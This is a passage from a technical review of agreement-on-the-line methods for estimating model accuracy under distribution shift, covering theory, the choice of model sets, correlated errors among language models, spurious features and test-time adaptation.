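| Kind of disagreement | Random weights | Training data | Wider than the training set, no penalty | Wider than the training set, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | different | different | exact line | approximate line |
| Shared-sample | different | same | exact line | approximate line |
| Shared-weight | same | different | no line | no line |

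Here "wider than the training set" means the hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. When it is narrower, none of the three kinds of disagreement follows a line.

In the formulas for the wide regime without a penalty, shared-sample disagreement is the product of a width factor, which is the same for both datasets, and a dataset factor that does not change with width. Changing the width therefore multiplies disagreement by the same amount on both datasets, so the points fall on a straight line through the origin. For independent disagreement, each dataset adds a constant that does not depend on the width, which shifts the line but keeps it straight. Shared-weight disagreement contains two terms that vary differently with width, so no single line can describe it.

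Squared error also follows a line in the same regime, with exactly the same slope as disagreement. The slope depends on the two covariances and on the nonlinear function in the hidden layer. But the intercepts of the two lines can differ, which Baek and colleagues had not observed in neural networks.

When the hidden layer is very wide, two models trained on the same data make the same predictions because their random weights no longer matter. Their disagreement therefore goes to zero on both datasets, but their error does not. This means the disagreement line passes through the origin. If the error levels off at 0.1 on the original data and 0.3 on the shifted data (invented numbers), and the slope is 2, the line would predict an error of 0.2 on the shifted data, which is a third too low.

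In this model, the intercept of the error line depends on the noise in the labels, so unlabeled data give the slope but not the intercept. When Lee and colleagues compared the theory with real data, they estimated the slope from unlabeled inputs but had to fit the intercept to the measured errors. ALine takes both from unlabeled data, so its estimates would be off by a constant in this model.

With a ridge penalty, the relation is no longer exact, but Lee and colleagues bound how far disagreement can deviate from the line. The bound shrinks to zero as the penalty does. For shared-sample disagreement, it also shrinks to zero as the hidden layer becomes much wider than the input. It is loosest when the width is close to the number of training examples.

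Most of the pairs that Baek and colleagues plotted resemble the shared-sample case, since the networks had the same training data but different starting weights. The shared-weight case roughly resembles fine-tuned copies that start from identical weights, whose disagreement also did not follow the accuracy line. The resemblance is only rough because training changes every layer of a real network.

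Lee and colleagues also trained random features models on real images, with 1,000 training examples and between 3,000 and 49,000 hidden units. They used CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10-C, Tiny ImageNet with its corrupted version, and patches from two Camelyon17 hospitals. Shared-sample disagreement followed a line on all three, although real images are not normally distributed and their labels are not weighted sums of pixels.

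The squared error did not follow a clear line, especially on Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to *concept shift*, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Disagreement doesn't depend on labels, so concept shift can scatter the errors while the disagreement line stays straight. This would mislead a developer who relied on the agreement line as a check. Baek and colleagues did not see this pattern in their Camelyon17 networks, whose agreement was as scattered as their accuracy.

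### Linear classifiers with a common direction

Random features regression is evaluated by squared error and has no classes. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) show in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* that agreement on the line also occurs for linear classifiers on normally distributed classes, the setting Miller and colleagues studied.

They train their classifiers by gradient descent, which starts at random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the training error. They approximate the trained weights as a mixture of a random vector and the weights of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for the data. Training moves the weights from the random vector toward the optimal ones. They prove guarantees that agreement follows the line for classifiers of this form.

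A small calculation, which does not come from their paper, shows how such a mixture can supply the right overlap. Let the inputs be uncorrelated with equal variances, and let the optimal classifier have an ID accuracy of 97.7%, which is 2 in probits. Give each classifier unit-length weights with a component c along the optimal direction, and let the rest be random. With many inputs, the random parts of two classifiers are nearly perpendicular. The probit of each classifier's ID accuracy is then 2c, and two classifiers with the same c have scores with a correlation of c². For a shift that halves every probit:

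| c | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Correlation r | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement if on the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.1% | 59.9% | 0.06 | 58.9% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.25 | 76.6% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.8 | 94.5% | 78.8% | 0.64 | 92.9% | 80.2% | 76.8% |

Better classifiers have more of the optimal direction in common, so their errors overlap more. Pairs range from nearly independent for poor classifiers to strongly correlated for good ones. Agreement stays within a point of the accuracy line for the first two pairs but is 3.4 points too high for the best pair. A line fitted to the three pairs has a slope of 0.61 instead of 0.5, and ALine-S would estimate 82.0% for the best classifier, whose true OOD accuracy is 78.8%. The agreement lines of the six real shifts were also too high for good networks, though usually by less.

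The 2025 result changes one conclusion of the 2022 paper, which had found matching lines only in neural networks. Logistic regression, one of the linear models in the earlier experiments, has a training loss with a single minimum. If training runs to the end, the starting weights do not affect the result, so two runs on the same data give the same classifier. The theory relies on randomness that remains after training, which may be why the lines for the earlier linear models did not match. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

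The 2025 paper also proves that the scatter of agreement around its line has a lower bound proportional to the scatter of accuracy around its own line. In this model, if a set of classifiers has widely scattered accuracy, its agreement can't fall close to a line. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter report that experiments on CIFAR-10-C shifts support their findings.

The bound has not been shown to hold for deep networks, and it does not hold for every kind of model and shift. In the random features experiments on Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet, disagreement fell on a line but error did not. The theory also approximates trained classifiers by a mixture with a single optimal direction. In a deep network, the features change during training, and two architectures may learn different ones, so the overlap between the two networks depends on which features they learn and how the shift changes them. The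 Gaussian analysis applies to a deep network only if its final features change by a common scale under the shift. Networks updated on the test inputs can come close to meeting this condition.

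## Which models must be in the set

A developer can't control the shift but can choose the models whose agreements go into the fit. ALine needs models whose disagreement rises by about the right amount from the ID data to the OOD data. If their errors are too alike, the agreement line lies near the diagonal, where ID and OOD agreement are equal, and the accuracy estimates are too high.

### How errors add up to agreement

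Two models agree on an input if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer. For two models with the same accuracy a,

Agr = 2a − 1 + e(1 + s)

where e is the share of inputs that both models get wrong and s is the share of those inputs on which their wrong answers coincide. Both models are right on a share 2a − 1 + e of the inputs, and the matching errors add e × s.

In an invented example, two networks are each right on 95% of the ID data and agree on 93% of it, so e(1 + s) is 0.03. Each has an OOD accuracy of 84%, and the agreement line from the earlier three-model example would put their OOD agreement at about 81%. For that to hold, e(1 + s) has to grow to 0.13, which happens, for instance, if both networks are wrong on the same 9% of the OOD inputs and give the same wrong answer on a little under half of those.

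Now suppose the two networks are near copies, each right on 84% of the OOD inputs. On 14% of these inputs both are wrong, and on 80% of those they give the same wrong answer. They then agree on 93.2% of the OOD data, as often as on the ID data, although each has lost 11 points of accuracy. A set of such pairs gives a line along the diagonal, so ALine-S would estimate their OOD accuracy at 95%. If the errors overlap too little, agreement falls too far and the estimates come out too low.

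Without labels, a developer can measure agreement but not e or s. An agreement line near the diagonal is therefore ambiguous, because a harmless shift produces one too. For example, fine-tuned language models lost little accuracy between the two halves of MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other.

### How many models, and of how many designs

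Baek and colleagues measured how ALine-D's error depends on the number of networks in the set. They drew random sets of 3 to 463 networks for CIFAR-10.1 and the fog images of CIFAR-10-C, and of 3 to 48 networks for ImageNetV2, and averaged the error over three draws. On CIFAR-10.1 the error dropped quickly as the sets grew. On ImageNetV2 it started at about 2.5 points and declined. On fog it was below 1.8 points even for the smallest sets and did not fall with more networks. They concluded that fewer than 15 networks can be enough where agreement is on the line.

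Adding networks makes the fitted line less noisy, but it can't close a gap between the agreement line and the accuracy line. This would explain why the estimation error soon stops falling.

The random draws contained both strong and weak networks, which give a better estimate of the line than networks of similar accuracy. A developer who trains three networks with the best settings she knows will probably get similar ID accuracies, so she should add networks trained for a shorter time.

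Baek and colleagues also compared sets of networks of one design with sets of mixed designs, averaging over ten random draws. On CIFAR-10.1 and fog, 20 networks of varied designs gave lower estimation errors than 20 PreActResNet18 networks, a common convolutional design. On fMoW, ten DenseNet121 networks did better than ten of varied designs, so variety in design does not guarantee a better estimate. The fMoW result is the weaker of the two, however, because the collection contains only 11 DenseNet121 networks, so the ten draws of ten were almost the same set each time.

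### Checkpoints of one training run

Using checkpoints from a single training run takes the least compute of any way to build a set, but one might expect it to fail because the checkpoints share the same starting weights and training data. Baek and colleagues tested checkpoints from the CIFAR-10 run described earlier and from a ResNet50 saved after every pass through ImageNet.

| Model set | Error on CIFAR-10.1 | Error on ImageNetV2 |
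|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 1.11 points | 2.06 points |
| Checkpoints of one run | 2.19 points | 3.61 points |

Using checkpoints nearly doubles the errors, but they are still smaller than those of average confidence and plain agreement for separately trained networks on the same shifts. The errors are averaged over the whole run, including early checkpoints that nobody would deploy, so they do not give the error for the finished network. Both runs also trained a network from scratch, which moves the weights much further than fine-tuning a pretrained network does.

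### Three kinds of randomness in fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes one foundation model several times gets copies that start from the same pretrained weights. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested three ways of making the copies differ, one at a time:

- random linear heads, where each copy starts with different random weights in its last layer
- data order, where each copy sees the same training examples in a different order
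- data subsets, where each copy trains on its own random 10% of the examples

In every set, the copies also trained for different lengths of time so that their ID accuracies varied. For the image tasks, the main experiment trained only a linear head on frozen CLIP features. For the language tasks, it updated all the weights of GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M with a very small learning rate, in 450 fine-tuning runs.

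The next table gives ALine-D's mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true score. For a network with 70% accuracy, an error of 10% is 7 points, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier errors in points. The two question-answering columns use SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset. SNLI tests the same task as MNLI, with sentences from a different source.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10-C (CLIP, frozen features) | Amazon questions (GPT-2 Medium) | Reddit questions (GPT-2 Medium) | SNLI (OPT-125M) |
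|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear heads | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Data order | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Data subsets | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Random heads have the lowest error in every column. The other copies lay on the same accuracy line, so their larger errors come from the agreement lines described earlier, which lie near the diagonal.

Even the 14.64% error on CIFAR-10-C is large, but most of it has little to do with the model set. It is an average over all 19 corruptions, including three kinds of noise and one kind of blur that had no strong agreement line. In a similar set of CLIP classifiers, the errors on those four ranged from 37% to 66%. The error over the remaining corruptions was 5.44%.

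The advantage of random heads held up in most of the further tests. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 common objects in four styles, estimates from classifiers with random heads had errors between 10% and 14%, depending on the training style. Varying the data order instead gave errors from 21% to 110%, and varying the data subset gave errors from 78% to 3,078%. An estimate can't exceed 100% accuracy, so an average error of 3,078% is only possible if some of the classifiers were barely better than guessing, because the error is a percentage of the true accuracy.

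Using only 10% of the data could itself have changed the result, so the study repeated the comparison with the models in all three kinds of set trained on the same amount of data. Different learning rates and batch sizes did not change the result for CLIP classifiers, and three fine-tuning methods that update only a small part of the network did not change it for GPT-2.

The one exception was on SNLI, when OPT-125M and GPT-2 Medium kept their features frozen. Random heads were best for OPT-125M (5.4%, compared with 12.4% for data order and 8.6% for subsets), while subsets were slightly better than random heads for GPT-2 Medium (5.3% compared with 5.9%).

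Earlier work on networks trained from scratch found that different data subsets produce the most disagreement on ID data. The 2024 study suggests that its result differs because ALine depends on how far agreement falls between ID and OOD data, whereas the earlier work looked only at ID data, and because each kind of randomness may affect light fine-tuning differently from training from scratch.

### Why the starting weights of the head matter

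The study offers no theory for the effect of random heads, but the way a linear head learns may explain it. Each training step changes the head's weights by a weighted sum of the training images' features. Along directions in feature space where those features have only small components, the weights therefore stay close to their initial values. These initial values have little influence on ID data, because the features of ID images also have only small components in those directions.

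The features of a corrupted image may extend further in those directions, and the random leftover then affects the prediction. Two heads with different starting weights have different leftovers, so they disagree more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Two heads with the same starting weights have the same leftover and tend to be wrong together, even if they see the training data in different orders.

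The leftover influence of the random starting weights also helps explain why the two lines match for linear models on CLIP features but did not for the earlier linear models on raw pixels. The features alone aren't enough, since the lines did not match when classifiers on the same CLIP features differed only in data order or training subset. The classifiers needed random starting weights and training short enough to preserve some of their influence. Even classifiers trained on only ten images per class followed both lines when their heads started from random weights.

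Fine-tuning the whole network should make the source of randomness matter less, because the pretrained weights also change differently in each copy. In the study, the three kinds of set differed less with full fine-tuning than with frozen features. The study describes training from scratch as the extreme case. ResNet18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, for up to 200 passes through the data, gave matching lines on the snow images for all three kinds of set.

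The error figures support this only in part. For fully fine-tuned CLIP networks on CIFAR-10-C, subsets did nearly as well as random heads (33.57% against 29.37%), but data order did far worse (69.98%). Random heads also had twice the error they had with frozen features. For BERT, another language model, data order was about as good as random heads on the Reddit questions (9.16% against 8.62%). For GPT-2 Medium on the same questions, the two errors still differed by a factor of almost three.

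Language models that write out an answer, rather than marking a stretch of the passage, did not need random heads. They have no new linear head, so the study instead randomized the starting weights of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. On the Amazon questions, ALine-S had errors of 13.93% with random starting weights, 12.05% with different data orders and 16.43% with different data subsets, and all three kinds of set gave matching lines. The study attributes the match to the many possible word sequences, which give the copies more ways to differ. These runs also used a learning rate several hundred times higher than that of the answer-marking runs, which may have contributed.

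The method failed without fine-tuning. The study tested pretraining checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B directly on question answering. The linear relation between ID and OOD scores was weak for both accuracy and agreement. Checkpoints with similar ID scores had widely different OOD scores, so there was no accuracy line for agreement to match. By contrast, the ResNet checkpoints of Baek and colleagues came from training on the task itself.

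### Mixing several foundation models

Copies of one foundation model may agree too much. Models built on different foundation models might agree too little, or by amounts that depend on how similar their pretraining data was, which would scatter the points. They might also not share an accuracy line.

Neither problem appeared in the eleven fine-tuned language models mentioned earlier, even though their pretraining data ranged from books to news articles and Reddit posts. Two of them, Alpaca and Vicuna, are versions of Llama trained to follow instructions. The study's tentative explanation is that the text collections were more alike than their names suggest.

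A mixed set can also improve the estimate. When the study combined random heads with several base models, ALine-D's error on SNLI was 2.90%, compared with 11.70% for copies of OPT-125M alone. On the Amazon questions, the error was 3.61%, compared with 6.34% for GPT-2 Medium alone. On the Reddit questions, the mixed set did no better (3.61% against 3.48%). These comparisons are rough because the sets contain different models.

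Image models are less uniform. Earlier research had shown that linear classifiers on the features of CLIP, EfficientNet and other image networks pretrained on different data follow different accuracy lines. If a developer fits one agreement line through such a mixture, its slope and intercept may not match those of any group. She can instead fit a line for each group, as long as each has at least three models, or build the set from one pretrained network with random heads. The second option needs only one download, and a linear head takes little compute to train.

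### When language models make the same mistakes

The mixed set contained language models of up to seven billion parameters, the newest from 2023. Most language models now in use are much larger, and people usually prompt them without fine-tuning. Research from 2024 to 2026 has found that such models' errors overlap strongly.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured s from the formula above, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used stored answers from two public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice exam questions.

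| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | s, average over pairs | s if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Let s be the share of the questions both models miss on which they give the same wrong answer. Differences in s can change agreement by several points. If two models are each right on 80% of the questions and both miss 12%, they agree on 76% of the questions when s is 0.33 and on 79.2% when s is 0.60.

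ALine can still work when s is high, because a high s raises both ID and OOD agreement, and ALine corrects for the gap between agreement and accuracy on the ID data. The estimate goes wrong only if the models' errors overlap too much or too little on the OOD data for the line to hold. In the previous section's Gaussian model, agreement between classifiers with highly correlated scores fell less than accuracy did. If language models behave the same way, ALine would tend to overestimate their OOD accuracy.

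Kim, Garg and colleagues also asked which pairs have the most similar errors. When two models came from the same company, s was 0.07 higher on HuggingFace and 0.02 higher on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where s was about 0.055 higher when one of the two models was more accurate by one standard deviation. Choosing models from different companies is therefore not enough to make their errors independent. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had not announced any connection between the models. Near copies like these agree on almost every input, so a developer can find them without labels and drop one.

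Errors may also be converging over time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity called CAPA, which removes the agreement that two models would reach by chance given their accuracies:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA compares the observed agreement between models with the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. On questions with ten options, two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree 81.1% of the time. If they actually agree 92% of the time, CAPA is 0.58. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises as models become more capable. A developer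 can compute CAPA on ID data but not on unlabeled OOD data, because chance agreement depends on accuracy.

Models also agree on questions without a right answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, asked 18 models to rank the sentences of web documents by importance. After they removed the overlap that sentence position and length would explain, the top choices of typical pairs of models overlapped more than twice as much as those of pairs of human readers. The excess overlap was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. These results don't directly measure errors, but they show that recent models can agree more for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

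Models can overlap heavily in their wrong answers to hard questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on *MMLU-Pro*, which has more than 12,000 exam questions, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer on a typical question, but the actual share varied roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer, although an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

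Errors overlap similarly in specialized subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of this difference. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

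Scoring a model by how often it matches a stronger model, the judge, has the same weakness because it measures plain agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that this overstates the accuracy of models weaker than the judge. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy scores a model with 60% accuracy that fails on every question the judge fails on. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those questions, the weaker model scores 72%. Goel and colleagues found a related bias when the judge reads free-text answers and decides whether they are right. Qwen2.5-72B scored its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, but on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

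### Choosing language models that fail differently

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to predict without labels which models make different errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they compressed the two models' answers separately and together. If joint compression saves a lot of space, the two models share many patterns in how they write. They corrected this measure for how often each character occurs.

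Tieman and Markou compared the result with the models' shared errors on ten other benchmarks, after removing the overlap expected from chance and from tempting wrong options. The more differently two models wrote, the less their errors overlapped. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning, and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Average excess overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different ones. With accuracy held fixed, distance in meaning alone did not predict the overlap.

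A correlation of −0.216 is weak, so the method can make a varied set more likely but can't guarantee one. Simply choosing the models with the least overlap is not a good alternative, because too little overlap makes the estimates too low.

The figures for large language models describe error overlap within a test set, whereas ALine depends on how that overlap changes between ID and OOD data. Testing this would require collecting the same prompted models' answers to a familiar and a shifted set of labeled questions, then fitting the accuracy and agreement lines. Leaderboards already store many such answers, so the test would take little computation.

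Deciding what counts as ID data would be harder, because a prompted model has not been trained on a labeled dataset for the task. A developer could substitute any labeled questions close to the task, but the models' accuracies on those questions and the new ones might not fall on a single line. The accuracies of the OLMo-7B checkpoints on two sets of reading-comprehension questions did not.

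## Which distribution shifts break the line, and how adapting the models can restore it

Choosing a better set of models can't help when their ID and OOD accuracies don't fall on a line, as with the Gaussian noise images in CIFAR-10-C. Kim and colleagues report that networks with 92% to 95% ID accuracy score anywhere from 10% (chance) to 50% on these images. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.8, the ALine-S estimates for these networks differ by less than 8 points, while their true accuracies differ by up to 40. ALine's average error was more than 10 points on the noise images (the paper gives both 10.76 and 11.99), compared with 0.93 on the snow images.

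A plot of OOD against ID accuracy can go wrong in several ways. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, list five patterns, the first four of which come from an earlier large study:

- a rising line, as on ImageNetV2
- a vertical streak, where models with similar ID accuracy have very different OOD accuracy
- a flat line near the bottom, where every model does badly on the OOD data
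- a cloud without a trend
- a falling line, where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy

The networks tested on Gaussian noise form a vertical streak. Teney and colleagues suggest that patterns other than the rising line become more likely as the shift gets larger, though they call this ordering informal. The size of the accuracy drop is a poor guide to whether the line holds. Kim and colleagues found a strong line on ImageNet-R, where the test images are paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a weak one on iWildCam, where the test images are photographs from new cameras.

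### Changes of direction and shape

In the Gaussian model described earlier, all linear classifiers stay on one line if the shift multiplies the class means by one factor and the covariance by another. The line can break if the class means point in a new direction, or if the covariance changes by different factors in different directions.

Gaussian noise changes the shape of the data's covariance, which would explain why it weakened the accuracy line much more than covariance-matched noise did in the earlier experiment. In photographs, it obscures fine, pixel-to-pixel detail before it affects broad patches of light and color. Of two networks with the same ID accuracy, the one that relies more on fine detail therefore loses more accuracy.

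### Features that mislead on the new data

Besides scattering the models, a change in the direction of the class means can make those that do better on ID data do worse on OOD data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, where the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. The ground is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. If the OOD pictures show cows on sand and camels on grass, a classifier that uses the ground does better on ID data and worse on OOD data than one that ignores it.

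In this example with invented numbers, the classifier adds a score for the animal's shape to b times a score for the ground. Within each class, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The shape score has a class mean of 1 on both the ID and OOD data, while the ground score has a class mean of 0.6 on the ID data and −0.6 on the OOD data.

| Weight on the ground (b) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
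|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 87.1% | 78.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.8% | 70.8% |

The classifier with the highest ID accuracy has the lowest OOD accuracy, more than 13 points below the classifier that ignores the ground. The old and new class means have a cosine similarity of only 0.47, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Teney and colleagues found lines that slope downward on Camelyon17, the tumor dataset. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds and retrained only the last layer. For each network they used ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. The new seeds made little difference, but when classifiers built on the same network differed in the number of passes, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

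The ID accuracies of these classifiers lay close together, so the pattern was hard to see for some networks. Teney and colleagues therefore trained 24,000 more classifiers with an extra penalty that pushes them to rely on different features. These covered a much wider range of ID accuracies, and their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical streak instead of falling lines. The networks differ in overall OOD accuracy, which hides the trend within each one. Some of the scatter that Miller and colleagues saw on Camelyon17 may have a similar cause, although they varied the networks in other ways.

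Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five datasets other than Camelyon17, using ordinary training methods and no diversity penalty. Two of them, a collection of scientific papers with a shift over time and a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, showed a clear trade-off. The training epoch with the best ID accuracy was often not the one with the best OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. One reason is that many studies keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, which removes the models that would reveal an inverse correlation.

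If a developer uses the checkpoints of one run as the model set, their accuracies on such a dataset may follow a curve that turns downward. A straight line does not fit that curve, and the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy is then the wrong one to choose. Teney and colleagues compared accuracies, so their results do not show whether the agreement between the same classifiers would rise, fall or scatter.

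### Wrong labels in the training data

Label errors can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) labeled handwritten digits by whether they were below five. They colored the digits so that color partly predicted the label, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained small networks until they fitted every training label, including the flipped ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

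In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks on a version of fMoW, a dataset that normally has a strong accuracy line. In this version, the region of the world partly predicted the label, and each training label had a 50% probability of being noisy.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit every training label? | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
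| clean | yes | rise together |
| noisy | yes | move in opposite directions |
| noisy | no | rise together, but less closely |

The networks in the last row had stopped training early, were narrower, or had stronger regularization. The trend reversed only when the data had both noisy labels and a spurious feature and the networks had memorized the noise.

To fit a wrong label, the network has to put weight on features unrelated to the class, because the features that determine the class predict the correct label. These weights do little harm on ID data, where the irrelevant features average out, but a shift in those features can change the prediction.

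For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage. They assume that the shift leaves the relevant features alone and, on average, pushes the irrelevant ones against the classifier's weights. An input that the classifier put in the positive class before the shift then changes sides with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

where

- k is the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses
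- τ and M are its smallest and largest weights on them, ignoring signs
- γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against these weights
- σ is the random spread of the shift in each feature
- C is the highest score of any input before the shift.

The bound holds if C is at most τγk. With weights of 1, γ = 0.3, σ = 1 and C = 10, at least 86% of these inputs cross the decision boundary if the classifier uses 100 irrelevant features, and at least 99.8% if it uses 200.

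More training data made the problem worse in a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones. A larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier spread its weight over more irrelevant features to fit them. As the training set grew, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell. Without label noise, both rose. The inverse relation was strongest when the shift pointed directly opposite to the classifier's weights, and it changed to the usual positive relation as the two became perpendicular.

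Sanyal and colleagues mention agreement on the line only as related work, so their experiments do not show what ALine would estimate for networks that have memorized wrong labels. Their results do suggest that a developer with noisy training labels should prefer networks whose training stopped before they fit every label, although even these had a weaker accuracy line.

### Whether the benchmarks contain such shifts

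Spurious features can produce falling lines, yet rising lines are common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the choice of benchmarks. Researchers use these datasets to test whether a training method avoids spurious features, and ordinary training often does best. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show the line, so they argue that these datasets do not test whether a method avoids spurious features.

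A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. Non-causal correlations have to reverse on the OOD data or become much weaker relative to the noise. The reversed backgrounds of the cows and camels meet this condition. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change these correlations.

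ALine's small errors were measured on shifts with a strong accuracy line, and if this argument is right, spurious features do little harm in those shifts. A developer whose new data reverses a shortcut in the training data therefore can't assume errors of one or two points. The benchmarks are still useful for testing accuracy estimates, because models in use do encounter changes like those in re-created test sets, later satellite images and weather effects, even when no shortcut reverses.

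A dataset with a strong upward line overall can also contain a subset where the line slopes downward, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method, OODSelect, searches the OOD data for a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. They found coherent subsets like this in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the OOD data.

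Suppose model A is right on 60% of one half of the OOD data and 80% of the other half, while model B is right on 56% and 92%. B is better overall, with 74% against 70%. If B also has the higher ID accuracy, the two models fit a rising line, and ALine might estimate both overall accuracies correctly. Those estimates still wouldn't show that B is worse on the first half. Any method that estimates only one average has this limit. If the first half were the patients of one hospital ward, a developer would want a separate estimate for them, which requires measuring agreement on that subset and a line that holds there.

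Where the line might slope downward, a small number of labels may be the safer way to choose a model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that uses the predictions of all candidate models to decide which inputs a person should label. CODA first treats the models' consensus as provisional labels and estimates from them which classes each model confuses. It then repeatedly requests the label that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. Across 26 tasks, it found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. CODA is not designed to estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

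### Updating the networks on the new data

A developer can also change the networks. Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation often restores both lines. They tested seven methods:

- BN_Adapt recomputes the stored statistics of batch normalization layers.
- TENT and ETA also adjust the weights of these layers.
- SHOT updates all the layers that extract features.
- ConjPL trains the network on labels derived from its own predictions.
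- TTT trains it on a side task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.
- SAR is made for vision transformers, on which the other methods can collapse.

Most of these adaptation methods rely on batch normalization. During training, a batch normalization layer subtracts each signal's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and stores both values for later use. Noisy images produce signals with different means and spreads, so the stored values no longer fit. Recomputing them on the test images brings the signals back to the range the next layer was trained on.

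On the shifts with the weakest linear correlations, the original networks had R² values of at most 0.4. On Camelyon17, TENT raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. On Gaussian noise, it raised both to 1.0 from starting values of 0.18 and 0.39, but the paper's text and one of its tables differ on which starting value is for accuracy and which is for agreement.

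On ImageNet-C images with shot noise, another kind of pixel noise, adapted networks lay on a strong line even though they were still about 40 points less accurate than on ID data. Adaptation therefore did not create these lines simply by closing the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, which would put all networks near the diagonal. On CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and fMoW, where the lines were already strong, adaptation left them intact but did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

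### Why adaptation brings the line back

Kim and colleagues looked for the explanation in the Gaussian theory. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that takes the previous layer's features as input. For each class, they compared the mean and covariance of these features on clean CIFAR-10 images with those on the Gaussian noise images. If the theory applies, the clean and noisy means should differ only in scale, and so should the covariances. The cosine similarity between the two means, and between the two covariances, should then be close to 1.

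| Networks | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | Slope predicted by theory | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted, various architectures | 0.691 | 0.750 | – | – |
| BN_Adapt, various architectures | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| TENT, various architectures | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
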